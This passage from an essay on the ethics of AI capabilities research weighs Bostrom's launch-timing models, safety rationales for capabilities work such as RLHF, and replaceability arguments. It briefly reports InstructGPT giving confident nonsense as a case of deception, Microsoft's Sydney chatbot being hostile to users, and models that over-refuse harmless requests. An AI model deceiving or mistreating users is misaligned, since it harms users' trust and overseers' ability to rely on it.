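Bostrom expects a burst of safety progress once the system is finished, because researchers can then test it directly and use it to help with their work. In one of his scenarios, the system is five years away and safety work removes 5 per cent of the remaining risk each year until then. Once the system exists, the rate jumps to 70 per cent a year for nearly four months, then falls to 25 per cent for another year. Those 16 months remove almost half of the remaining risk, which would take more than 12 years at the earlier rate. The best pause before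 launch is about nine months if the risk starts at 20 per cent, and 1.3 years if it starts at 50 per cent.

If someone in that scenario could also speed up the five years of development, the best option in the model is to skip them, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". On this view, the researcher with the cheaper method is doing good work, provided somebody pauses at the end to check the result.

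The plan's weak point is the burst of safety progress it assumes, because Bostrom chose the size of that burst to illustrate the argument and nobody can measure it before the system exists. The plan also requires a developer to stop just when the reward is closest and its competitors are perhaps a few months behind. Bostrom worries that earlier pauses could discredit pausing before it is most useful, push the work towards less careful developers, or turn into a permanent ban.

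*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers a different drawback of waiting: existing systems remain dangerous during a pause. In its model, a pause also gives a lab time to learn, which makes later development safer, so a month's delay is worthwhile if the learning removes more danger than the month adds. The calculation is harder if computing power keeps growing during the pause, because the lab then has more of it when development resumes and may not follow the same path as before.

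### People who do not exist yet

Bostrom takes what he calls a person-affecting perspective, which counts only people who are alive now. He contrasts it with an impersonal perspective, which also counts everyone who might live later, including people who will exist only if we make certain choices. Almost all of his argument depends on which perspective is right.

Häggström cites an earlier estimate by Bostrom, which he considers conservative, that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. At current death rates, delaying superintelligence by a year would mean about 62 million more deaths, assuming that it would have prevented them all. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about six in a billion. Bostrom mentions in a footnote that he made a similar argument in 2003, when he showed that, from the impersonal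 perspective, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce the risk of extinction.

There are respectable reasons not to count future people. Someone who is never born isn't there to miss anything, so it is hard to say who suffers. Counting possible people equally can also imply that we should create happy people instead of helping those who already exist, which most people would find absurd.

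In replies to readers, Bostrom said the person-affecting stance may be one part of a more complicated ethical view, but he would not endorse it as the whole truth. He thinks it helps to work out the implications of each part separately. He also pointed out that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live.

That is a fair description of governments, but giving future people less weight is not enough to justify speed. Even if each future life counted for only a thousandth of a present one, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by six in a million. The estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives is speculative, and waiting could bring other dangers that superintelligence would have prevented. Even so, anyone who gives future people some weight and thinks that delay makes AI appreciably safer should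 want to wait much longer than the table suggests.

Häggström accuses Bostrom of leaving himself a way to deflect criticism, since he can tell readers who find the conclusion reckless that it follows from only one perspective, and leave the other perspective to a later paper that may never appear. Bostrom does state openly that his analysis is restricted to one perspective and that it does not by itself support any particular policy. But in his conclusion he calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without repeating that this holds only for people now alive.

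In 2025 Häggström called concern for the distant future an impractical detour in debates about AI, since AI might kill everyone now living by 2030. Bostrom's paper also considers only people now living, and on that basis the chance of dying in 2030 has to be weighed against the near certainty of dying within a century anyway. Häggström therefore has to appeal to future generations after all, or show that people alive now want something other than the longest possible life.

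### What people want besides more years

The second argument is good. Häggström asks what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 an ordinary person would accept in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He doubts she would accept even 1 per cent, and thinks she would more likely dismiss the question as crazy. Someone could reply that she is confused about her own interests, but launching superintelligence on that basis would be extremely paternalistic.

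Bostrom has some evidence that people want more life than they expect to. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. Relatives and others who answered for them underestimated how much the patients valued the time. This is a good reason to distrust healthy people who say that 70 years are enough. It is weaker evidence about whether people would gamble for centuries of extra life, because the patients were considering giving up months of a life they already had.

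He also considers what people want for one another. A grandmother might prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while a young man might prefer an earlier one for his parents' sake, and Bostrom thinks such wishes roughly cancel out. This leaves out people who want their family, their language or humanity to continue after everyone now alive has died. Even a modest wish of this kind has a large effect on the timing. If people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make survival more likely for those who come later, and the initial risk of 50 per cent falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's basic model would allow a wait of nearly 20 years instead of 9.4. The risk at launch would then be about 6 per cent instead of 19.

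Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk in his model can also represent the share of humanity that dies. In the model, a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies is then equivalent to the certain death of 97 per cent of people. Hardly anyone would kill 97 people so that three others could live for 1,400 years. Risking everyone's death at those odds seems worse, if anything, because it would probably leave no survivors to rebuild.

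Bostrom replied that the threshold marks only the point up to which a launch raises life expectancy under his assumptions, not what is acceptable, and that the later models include some of what the first one ignores. He added that killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers are the same. That distinction might help justify a government's decision not to ban AI, but it gives much less support to a company that builds and launches the system.

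Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, although a surgeon would need it before operating.

### The Faust parameter

Aaronson's limit of 2 per cent looks strict compared with 97 per cent. Häggström explains that Aaronson calls such a limit a person's "Faust parameter", after the scholar who sold his soul to the devil, and expects people to disagree about it.

Aaronson accepts a risk as high as 2 per cent because other things could wipe us out even if nobody builds advanced AI, and AI might save us from them. Unlike Bostrom's argument, this one weighs one chance of extinction against another and doesn't depend on the value of very long lives. It also works for people who care about future generations. But it requires AI to remove at least as much danger as it adds, so Aaronson's figure makes sense only if the other threats are fairly large and AI is good at stopping them.

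Häggström does not give his own Faust parameter. He would not object to a risk of 10⁻³⁰, and he thinks the present risk, which he puts at a double-digit percentage, is far too high. He is cautious about risks between those two. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". But he will not condemn a risk on that calculation alone, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous harms leads to well-known paradoxes.

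If each of 35 releases carries an independent 2 per cent risk, the total risk is just over one half. To keep the total within 2 per cent, the risk from each release would have to stay below roughly 0.06 per cent, or 1 in 1,700.

The risks from each release may not be independent. If every model relies on the same training methods, and the main uncertainty is whether those methods work at all, surviving the first ten releases is some evidence that the eleventh will be safe. The total risk would then rise more slowly. But each new model is more capable than the last, and a method that controls a weak system could fail on a strong one.

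A fixed limit also works differently from a trade-off. In Bostrom's simplest model, a long enough life can compensate for almost any risk short of certain death. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* instead considers only plans that stay under a ceiling on risk, so no benefit can make up for exceeding it. But a ceiling is difficult to apply because somebody has to know when it has been reached. When Bostrom adds safety tests to his model, he assumes that they usually cannot distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. Such tests could not show that a release's risk was below 1 in 1,700.

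### Could narrower systems do the job?

So far this section has compared superintelligence only with having no new AI at all, which makes superintelligence look better than it should. Many of the promised benefits are medical, and a system that designs drugs does not obviously need to be good at persuasion, business strategy and hacking. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, has been very useful to biologists and poses no realistic risk of taking over the world.

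The best argument for narrower systems uses Bostrom's own model. He concedes that specialised AI, or ordinary medical research, might produce treatments for ageing without superintelligence, and that this would justify waiting much longer for superintelligence. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years, the world could delay superintelligence for 50 years and fewer people would die during that time than in a ten-year delay at today's death rates.

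He gives no probability for such a breakthrough, although his results depend on it. If there were an even chance that narrower tools would give people now alive the same 1,400 years, life expectancy without superintelligence would be 720 years instead of 40, and the threshold would drop from 97 to 49 per cent. The best delay would change too, because fewer people would die while waiting.

The best argument for general systems is that research involves many different tasks. To find a drug that slows ageing, people have to read a vast literature, guess at a mechanism, design molecules, plan experiments and work out why most of them failed. A narrow tool speeds up one step, and the slowest of the others then limits progress. A general system could speed up nearly all of these steps and bring in ideas from fields that no biologist has time to follow. Some benefits, such as good advice on avoiding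 a war, may require a general system.

This is a strong reason to want systems with broad scientific ability. It is a weaker reason to want superintelligence soon, because many systems are possible between a protein predictor and a machine that outdoes the best humans at nearly everything. Clinical trials would also slow a general system's discoveries, at least at first. Until someone has tried hard to get the medical benefits from narrower or weaker systems, developers of superintelligence cannot claim that patients have no other hope.

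If the researcher's cheaper method also works for models trained only on biological data, she could share it with laboratories that build those models and withhold it from developers racing to build general systems. Her employer would probably object, but for reasons that have little to do with curing disease.

### Would a safe system still need defending?

Some objections to more capable AI would remain even if safety research succeeded completely, so that the most powerful systems did what their operators wanted and nobody lost control of them. Amodei himself accepts this. According to Häggström, Amodei's later essay *The Adolescence of Technology* covers lost jobs and concentrated power as well as misuse and AI that pursues the wrong goals.

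A system that did nearly all intellectual work better and more cheaply than people would leave them far fewer other kinds of work than earlier machines did. When the power loom replaced weavers, their children could do something else. People have lost work to machines for centuries, and inventors have seldom owed them a justification. Anyone who thinks AI is no different can point out that earlier machines eventually made most people richer and that new jobs appeared. Yet the mathematician from the first section might be rich and healthy and still feel she had lost the thing she was good at. Bostrom argued in his 2024 book *Deep Utopia* that life could remain meaningful after AI had made work unnecessary, though Häggström suspects most readers would find its scenarios repellent.

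Concentrated power is a more serious problem, and a perfectly obedient AI system could make it worse. Rulers and employers have always needed other people to grow food, collect taxes and fight. Much of those people's freedom depends on being able to refuse. A government or company with obedient machines would need people much less. Some owners would be generous, but nobody else could reliably force them to be.

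Bostrom mentions that the country or company that succeeds might gain more than others, but he sets the matter aside. His formula also gives life after a successful launch a positive value, which rules out lives worse than death. If some people would have such lives, 1,400 years of them would be a harm and could not count in favour of the launch.

He argues that a policy that gives priority to the worst off should favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a gamble and less time to wait for better odds. This answers critics who take for granted that caution is kinder to the poor. The argument holds only if the poor get the benefits, which a safe system does not guarantee.

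Humans could also lose control of their institutions without any machine disobeying. A ministry might let AI draft its rules because the drafts are better, and a court might let it assess evidence because it makes fewer mistakes. Each choice could be sensible, but after 20 years the officials might no longer understand the work well enough to notice a bad decision or take the job back. Citizens could still vote, but the people they elected would have little idea how to change what these institutions do.

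Defenders of the research can say that these are political problems. Parliaments can tax the owners of AI, share out the money and reserve some decisions for people, and it would be strange to expect an engineer to solve these problems before she improves a training method. This is the best argument for asking nothing more of her once the system is safe. But, as with Douglas's defence lawyer, it holds only if somebody else has taken on the job. If no parliament has done so when the system is ready, the company that launches it cannot use the division of labour as an excuse.

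## Does a safety purpose justify capabilities research?

The researcher with the cheaper training method could also argue that it will make AI safer. If she is right, this is a better defence than the promise of cures and longer lives, because it should persuade even people who care only about avoiding a catastrophe. AI researchers give four main reasons why capabilities research can reduce the danger. It produces the systems that safety researchers need to study, it creates AI that can help them, it may prevent a more sudden jump in capabilities later, and it keeps careful developers at the frontier, where they can set standards for everyone else.

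### Building a system in order to study it

*Confused why a “capabilities research is good for alignment progress” position*, a 2022 forum post, makes the first case well. Its author had given up research on AI strategy because so much depended on what form artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities in every area, would take. The post argues that safety researchers need to understand how AGI works, that they can't do so until capabilities research has progressed further, and that an early start gives them more time to use what they learn.

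The post's examples are language models. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, runs experiments on them that nobody could have run before these models existed. When people asked InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, questions it couldn't answer, it produced confident nonsense. That gave researchers a real, if crude, case of deception to work on.

The main objection is that most capabilities research isn't aimed at understanding anything. One commenter compared it to engine design, where an engineer who finds that a new design runs surprisingly well has learned very little unless she also put thermometers and pressure sensors inside. The post's author replied that nobody can put sensors in an engine that doesn't exist yet. That is true, but it justifies building the next engine only when people have learned most of what they can from the last one. Another commenter thought the language models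 of 2022 already left safety researchers plenty to do, and today's models are much stronger.

Some problems also take a long time to solve no matter what systems researchers can study. An expert who replied anonymously to 80,000 Hours imagined a problem that takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study and 10 years with one, in a world that would survive for only five years after AGI arrived. Researchers could solve half of the problem in those five years, but they would have to start on the other half ten years before AGI arrived. Making AGI arrive sooner would therefore take away time they needed.

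### Getting help from capable models

The second reason is that AI can do some of the safety research. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Amodei argues that today's models make this research far more productive than it was a few years ago. But nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, so nobody knows how much the extra productivity helps. Researchers may run ten times as many experiments and still not learn how to control a system smarter than they are.

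*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that faster capabilities research leaves less time to use each generation of models for safety research. If developers double their speed, so that a new generation arrives every six months instead of every twelve, researchers have half as long to use each one before something more dangerous replaces it. The world then reaches every level of capability with less safety research done.

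A company could make up for the lost time by using more of its models for safety work. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that companies won't do this, because those in a race want to use their people and their AI to stay ahead. The objection is also weaker against work that makes models better specifically at safety research, such as finding flaws in other models, than against work that makes them better at everything.

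### Avoiding a sudden jump

An overhang is a gap between what people could do with the available technology and what they have done. If researchers hold back while chips get cheaper and more plentiful, whoever starts again could make several years of progress at once, and nobody would have time to adjust. Another expert who replied to 80,000 Hours argues similarly that if companies spend heavily now, they will have less room to increase spending suddenly just before AGI, and the world will have longer to live with systems that are close to it.

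The safety argument for early capabilities research works only if that research makes progress more gradual. If it just makes everything happen sooner, a commenter on the 2022 post said, it is like having all the safety researchers hibernate for a few years. Another commenter compared two options using made-up numbers. Safety researchers could have ten years but be able to study the kind of AI that will become AGI only in the last two, or they could have six years and be able to study it throughout. If a year of research is worth k times as much once that kind of AI exists, the first option is worth 8 + 2k and the second 6k, so the second is better if k is more than 2. That seems plausible for experiments on models and less plausible for negotiating a treaty, which takes about as long either way.

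Conjecture, a company that works on AI alignment, objects in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) that closing an overhang means discovering new capabilities sooner. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user asks a model to write out its reasoning before answering. For a few years only a small circle knew about the technique. Once it became widely known, companies began training models to reason this way, and the models improved. Conjecture thinks the delay helped by slowing progress.

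The cheaper training method is awkward to defend as a way of preventing jumps, because if she publishes it, everyone who owns chips can suddenly get twice as much training out of them.

### Staying at the frontier to set standards

The fourth reason is more political than scientific. The argument is that somebody will build the strongest systems, and it is better if those who do take the danger seriously. These developers can show that careful testing is practical, and governments and competitors will listen to them because of what they know about the latest models' abilities. One expert consulted by 80,000 Hours thought that concerned employees could also build support for safety inside their companies.

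But a careful company has to keep up with careless ones to stay at the frontier, so it does much of the same work at a similar speed. It also gives its competitors one more rival to beat. Working at a leading company may also change people's views. The same expert would not be surprised if someone joined one to learn skills, made friends there and came to think the risk was overblown, without ever hearing an argument that would have convinced them at the start.

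A company that justifies capabilities research by its influence on safety standards should be able to name standards that others adopted because of its leading position. It also has to explain why it could not have promoted them with a model slightly behind the best.

### The case of human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which the first section described as a mixed case, trains a language model on human ratings. It starts with a model that can already continue a piece of text. The model writes two answers to a question, and a person picks the better one. Developers collect many such choices and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them by giving each answer a score. In the usual version, if two answers have scores a and b, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^(b − a)). An answer that scores two points higher than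 another therefore has a predicted 88 per cent chance of being preferred. The developers then adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Safety researchers wanted to train AI on human ratings because it is very hard to write down what people want from a machine. King Midas, for example, asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and did not exclude his food. With human ratings, nobody has to write a complete rule in advance. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) showed that the ratings could be cheap, since 5,000 of them took about five hours and would cost $36 at the American minimum wage.

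Paul Christiano defends his work on RLHF at OpenAI in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He says he thought the simplest plausible ways of aligning AI involved people judging what it did. He expected simple versions of this approach to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well until it was too late to stop it. But he thought researchers could study those problems better once the basic method worked. He also denies that RLHF is automatically good for safety.

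RLHF was also very valuable commercially. A model trained only to continue text may answer a question with more questions or with abuse, and RLHF let companies discourage such answers. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano argued that RLHF mattered little to AI companies' profits at the time, since training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also thought that safety researchers were too few to contribute much to total progress by accident, and that others would have developed the method anyway. A critic replied in the comments that ChatGPT owed its success mostly to RLHF, and that it had drawn about $10 billion into AI and started a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano estimated that AGI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT at all,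 while the critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks.

Soon afterwards, Microsoft released a chatbot that called itself Sydney and was often hostile to users. The critic took this as evidence that a company could not sell a chatbot without RLHF. The evidence is suggestive, but it depends on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had not used RLHF.

Both estimates are guesses, and even the higher one is under four months. Deciding whether the work was worth it would also require an estimate of how many weeks of safety progress RLHF provided, which is at least as hard to make.

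Three weeks after Christiano's post, Conjecture replied that progress is exponential at first, so a small push early on can bring a catastrophe much closer. This is only partly right. If capabilities double every year and a discovery makes AI 5 per cent more capable, every later milestone arrives about 26 days sooner, whether the discovery came early or late. The effect grows only if the discovery also speeds up later progress, for instance by attracting investors and rivals. ChatGPT did attract them, so the critic's worry about a race is more serious than Conjecture's worry about exponential progress.

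Conjecture's other argument is better. People gain money, prestige and excitement by finding reasons to advance capabilities, and one group can act on such a reason without anyone else's agreement. So we should expect to hear many plausible safety rationales even if most are wrong. That is why Conjecture wants the case for any such capabilities work to be overwhelming.

### Can anyone tell the two kinds of work apart?

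Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to separate safety from capabilities by measurement. The title refers to their worry that developers could present ordinary improvements in capability as safety progress. They gave each of 26 chat models a capabilities score, based on the single factor that best explained the models' results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. That factor accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation between models. They then ranked the models by this score and by each of several safety benchmarks (standard tests), and calculated how closely the rankings agreed.

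The table shows some of Ren and colleagues' results. A correlation of 100 per cent means that the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to do worse on safety. For comparison, the capabilities tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another.

| What the benchmark is meant to test | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
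| Recognising what is ethical | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Resisting computer-generated attacks | GCG | −28% |
| Avoiding stereotypes when the facts are unclear | BBQ Ambiguous | −37% |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP Biosecurity | −88% |

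Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capabilities. A company could therefore report better safety scores on many of them just by training a larger model. The high correlation for MT-Bench is a problem for measuring alignment by how much people like a model's answers, as RLHF does during training.

These correlations compare whole models, so they cannot show what a particular research project contributed. A property can also matter for safety even if it improves with capability, though if it always did so, nobody would need a special research programme to improve it.

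Later studies support the general finding but complicate it. For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of the benchmarks for their main analysis. Model rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to rankings on capabilities tests than to one another, though more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests were an exception. Models that did well on those tests tended to do badly on tests of whether they also refuse harmless requests, so these benchmarks seem to measure something separate.

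The result can also depend on how researchers count mistakes. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested models on R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of what AI agents did and decides which are unsafe. Across 20 models, average accuracy on safe and unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with scores on a general knowledge test, but the share of safe records that models correctly recognised correlated at only 0.16. The second correlation had been 0.85 among the first nine models, so small samples can be misleading.

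So researchers can sometimes distinguish safety research from capabilities research, but not by the name of the benchmark or team alone. Ren and colleagues point out that people often accept work as safety research because a safety team did it, and that companies and grant applicants gain from using the label.

### Differential progress

A more useful test is whether a project speeds up safety more than capabilities. Researchers call this differential progress. Suppose a project brings forward by one month the date when somebody builds an AI that could escape human control, and by six months the date when researchers learn how to control it. The project has gained five months. If it brings both dates forward equally, it gains no time, even if its author cares about safety.

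To pass, a researcher would first have to try her method on a model and show that it makes the model safer without making it much more capable in general. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, gives some reason to think this is possible. It found that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability considerably more than general improvements in capability would predict.

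She would also have to show that larger models would not improve in the same way without her work, and consider what other people will do with her results. RLHF has trouble with the second requirement. One expert who replied to 80,000 Hours argued that aligning a language model makes it more useful without greatly improving its understanding of the world, so RLHF does fairly well on the comparison within one model. But RLHF also helped create a product that brought new money and competitors into the field, which no test of a single model could have shown.

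The cheaper training method would almost certainly fail this test. It halves the price of training models for safety researchers, but also for everyone else, and far more people work on capabilities than on safety. The same expert said that more efficient training of large models is the main kind of work likely to bring AGI sooner. The method might pass if her employer kept it secret and used it only for safety experiments, but few employers would do that.

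Passing this test does not guarantee that the total risk falls. Suppose a new method makes each use of a model 20 per cent less likely to cause serious harm, and people respond by using the model 50 per cent more. The expected harm then rises by 20 per cent (0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2). Safety also depends on how much a model could help someone who wants to cause harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) observes that GPT-5 is better than GPT-2 by ordinary standards but may be more dangerous, because it could help someone design a weapon, which GPT-2 could not do.

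*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) supports a simpler standard, which ranks safety projects by how much harm from AI they can be expected to prevent. Whether a project looks like capabilities research doesn't matter under this standard. The standard is right in principle, but applying it requires a forecast of everything the project will lead to, and whoever makes the forecast is likely to be optimistic.

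### Could safety research itself make things worse?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that safety work could make an eventual failure worse. They describe a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks you for chalk to improve her grip. Because the chalk would help her climb higher before she falls, she would die instead of breaking a few bones, so they conclude that you should not give it to her.

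Cappelen and colleagues' argument about AI has four premises. AI is certain to cause a serious failure at some point, meaning an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the outcome is likely to be. Safety measures make it likely that AI will be more powerful when this happens. And people should not do things that they expect to make the world worse. They conclude that people should not make AI safer in this way, though they do not object to measures such as sterilising surgical instruments, which don't help anything to become more dangerous.

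The argument can hold even if the safety measure is not certain to fail. Suppose that without the measure an AI system will definitely kill 10,000 people. With it, the chance of disaster falls to 10 per cent, but by then the system is powerful enough to kill a million. Expected deaths rise from 10,000 to 100,000, and the measure would have to reduce the chance of disaster below 1 per cent to be worthwhile.

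Cappelen and colleagues doubt the optimistic reply that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. Safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, they argue, and each step toward perfection is harder than the last, while causing damage takes no precision. They also think that even if safety and danger stayed roughly in balance, danger would sometimes get ahead, and one such moment with a very powerful system could be disastrous.

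Another reply is to limit the damage when AI fails. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this for similar reasons, but they concede that measures that both prevent failures and soften them may be a good idea. In the climbing analogy, handles fixed to the rock might let the climber get higher and still fall less hard, because she could grab them on the way down.

The most convincing reply is that later failures matter too. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city. If you can save only the village, you should, even though the first attack will then be on the town. They answer that the future of AI is less certain than the terrorist's plan, and that a small early disaster might prevent a larger one. It might, but only if people stop, or at least become much more careful, after the early disaster. If companies fix the immediate problem and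 carry on, the world suffers the small disaster and remains exposed to the large one.

Readers who discussed *AI Safety* on a forum also argued that withholding safety measures may not keep AI weak, because companies are pressing ahead without any promising way to align powerful AI. They added that many people worried about AI most want a pause, which would hold back AI development rather than help it continue.

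The argument therefore fails as a general case against safety research, but it does apply to methods like RLHF, which helped companies sell their models and so gave them the money and the motive to build stronger ones. Anyone who works on a similar method has to ask whether it would have the same effect.

### How much ordinary work do these reasons cover?

The need to study real systems could justify building a model and examining it thoroughly, but not building a new one every few months while safety researchers are still studying the last. The hope that AI will help with safety research justifies work on the abilities that safety researchers need, provided the company actually uses its models for that research.

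The other two reasons seem to justify much more research. If early progress always prevented a worse jump later, nearly all capabilities research would be good for safety, including work by people who had never thought about safety. That should make people suspicious of the argument, and anyone using it would still have to show that the research made progress smoother as well as faster. A company that wants to set standards can claim to need any research that keeps it at the frontier, but only if it is more careful than its competitors, who therefore can't make the same claim, and can show that it has had some influence.

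Much ordinary capabilities research has no plausible safety rationale. Making a chatbot more fun to talk to or a video generator cheaper to run does not help anybody control a dangerous system. Such work may not need a safety rationale if it adds very little risk. The expert whose questions about disclosure and investment bear on RLHF would let most student projects and academic machine learning go ahead without much scrutiny. But the same expert would avoid work that makes large general-purpose models cheaper to train unless it had a clear safety benefit or came with careful precautions.

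That seems a fairer rule than Conjecture's demand for overwhelming evidence, which would also stop many safety experiments that advance capabilities slightly. Biologists have defended gain-of-function experiments as preparation for future pandemics, but that purpose isn't enough to justify the experiments by itself either. The researcher with the cheaper method would have to say which safety experiments it makes possible, who will run them, and why her employer should not delay its next large model until the results are in.

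## Does it matter that someone else would do the work anyway?

If the researcher with the cheaper training method kept it to herself, someone else would probably discover it soon. Christiano defended his work on human feedback in a similar way, and a company can make the same argument about a whole model. If the claim is true, the danger of the work seems to matter little, because refusing would not make anyone safer.

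### Two arguments that sound alike

An engineer uses the replaceability argument when she claims that turning down a job would make no difference, because somebody just as good would take it. A company that uses the race argument thinks its choice makes a large difference. It claims that a less careful rival would build the same system if it stopped, so the world is safer if the company builds it first.

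Organisations can use the replaceability argument too. In July 2002 Tony Blair, then the British prime minister, said that if Britain stopped supplying arms, the result would be that "someone else supplies the arms that we supply" (quoted in Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don’t do it somebody else will*). This differs from a race argument because it doesn't depend on British weapons doing less harm than anyone else's.

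An AI researcher might argue both that her work doesn't speed up progress, because someone else would do it anyway, and that her presence makes the company safer. Both can be true only if the company could replace her skill but not her conscience. That is possible, since many good engineers apply for these jobs and fewer of them worry about extinction, but she would need evidence for it.

The replaceability argument, even when its premise is true, only removes an objection to taking the job. If someone else would do the same work, a researcher changes nothing by accepting. She still needs a reason to accept, and quite a small reason to refuse could outweigh it.

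### The scientist who works on chemical weapons

In his 1975 essay *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, the philosopher Jonathan Glover imagines a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover points out that this excuse would cover almost any wrong, since there is always somebody willing to be a hired killer or to run a gas chamber.

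A common reply is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover thinks this doesn't help, and cites the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that the description of the act has to include all the circumstances that affect its results. On this view, the scientist should ask what would happen if every qualified biologist took such a job whenever another would otherwise have taken it, and the answer is again that nothing would change.

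Glover believes results should decide what people do, so he looks for results the scientist has overlooked. If the scientist refused the job, he could look for more useful research, which an applicant who lost the job to him probably wouldn't do. His refusal might also make weapons work slightly less respectable among his colleagues, and he could campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. He might plan to take the job and do it badly, but then he would have to deceive people every day, and Glover doubts anyone can confine that habit to one part of his life.

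Some of these effects reinforce themselves, and Glover calls them spirals. When people start to sell a currency, others lose confidence in it and sell too. Resignations from an AI company could also spiral if each one made it easier for the next person to leave and harder for the company to recruit. But nobody can say in advance how many resignations it would take to start a spiral.

Glover admits that the overlooked effects sometimes count in favour of taking the job. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other offers may do more good by accepting it. Few researchers at the leading AI companies are in that position, because most could find other well-paid work.

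### Small shares of a large effect

Glover treats "it makes hardly any difference" separately from "it makes no difference". He imagines 100 armed bandits who raid a village and each take one villager's lunch. A week later they feel guilty, but realize that each lunch consists of 100 beans and that nobody would notice losing one. So each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. The villagers are as hungry as before, but the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm", in Glover's words, quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013).

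Glover draws from this what he calls the principle of divisibility, which holds that if 100 similar acts together cause a noticeable harm, each act causes a hundredth of it. He makes an exception for votes, where a sharp line separates winning from losing and a vote that doesn't affect the result has no direct effect.

*Thought experiment 11* (Edmonds, 2025) retells a related case from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers have a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button that increases every victim's pain by an amount too small to notice, and together they cause agony. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. He preferred the explanation that each torturer adds a little to every victim's pain, which comes to a great deal across all the victims, but he thought appealing to what the group does would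 be less controversial.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan told Edmonds that this solution is open to dispute. Turning a dial by one step for 1,000 people may not be as bad as turning it by 1,000 steps for one person. Small harms may not simply add up, and perhaps no number of mild headaches is as bad as a fatal illness.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that 5,000 researchers together bring a powerful AI system forward by one year, and that a replacement for any one of them would have done 90 per cent as well. Each researcher's equal share of the year is about 1.75 hours. One researcher's decision to take the job therefore brings the system forward by only a tenth of that, or about 10 minutes.

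Ten minutes can still matter when the system affects billions of people. About 1,200 people die worldwide in that time, so if the system is safe and can prevent every death, taking the job saves roughly that many lives. Suppose instead that the system could kill everyone, and that each extra year of safety research before it arrives lowers the chance of this by one percentage point. Ten minutes is about one fifty-thousandth of a year, so arriving that much earlier adds about one in five million to the chance that eight billion people die, or 1,600 expected deaths.

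If both assumptions hold, she causes more expected deaths than she prevents. If a year of safety research lowers the risk by only half a percentage point, the expected deaths fall to 800 and she prevents more than she causes, at least among people now alive. Replaceability makes her effect smaller but doesn't show whether it is good or bad, so she still has to decide whether it is better for AI to arrive earlier. McMahan's doubt has less force here than it does for headaches, because she exposes each person to a small added chance of the worst possible harm.

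The estimate of 10 minutes may also be too low. If the rejected candidate joins another AI company, the field has gained one more researcher, and the difference is closer to the full 1.75 hours. But the last of 5,000 researchers may add less than the average.

For discoveries, the calculation is different, because someone else would have made most of them eventually and the researcher's effect depends on how long that would have taken. If a competitor would have found a cheaper training method eight months later, the researcher has given the world eight months of cheaper training.

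### Answering for what a group does

The bandits are not quite replaceable, because if one of them stays at home, the beans he would have taken stay on the plates. If another bandit were waiting to replace anyone who dropped out, one bandit's refusal would leave the villagers just as hungry, and dividing the harm among the bandits would no longer give him a reason to refuse.

In *Complicity* (2000), the legal philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that people are accountable for what they take part in, even if they make no difference to the result. He discusses the Allied airmen who firebombed Dresden in 1945. So many planes took part that the city would have burned without any particular one of them. Kutz still holds the airmen accountable, because each intentionally did his part in something they did together.

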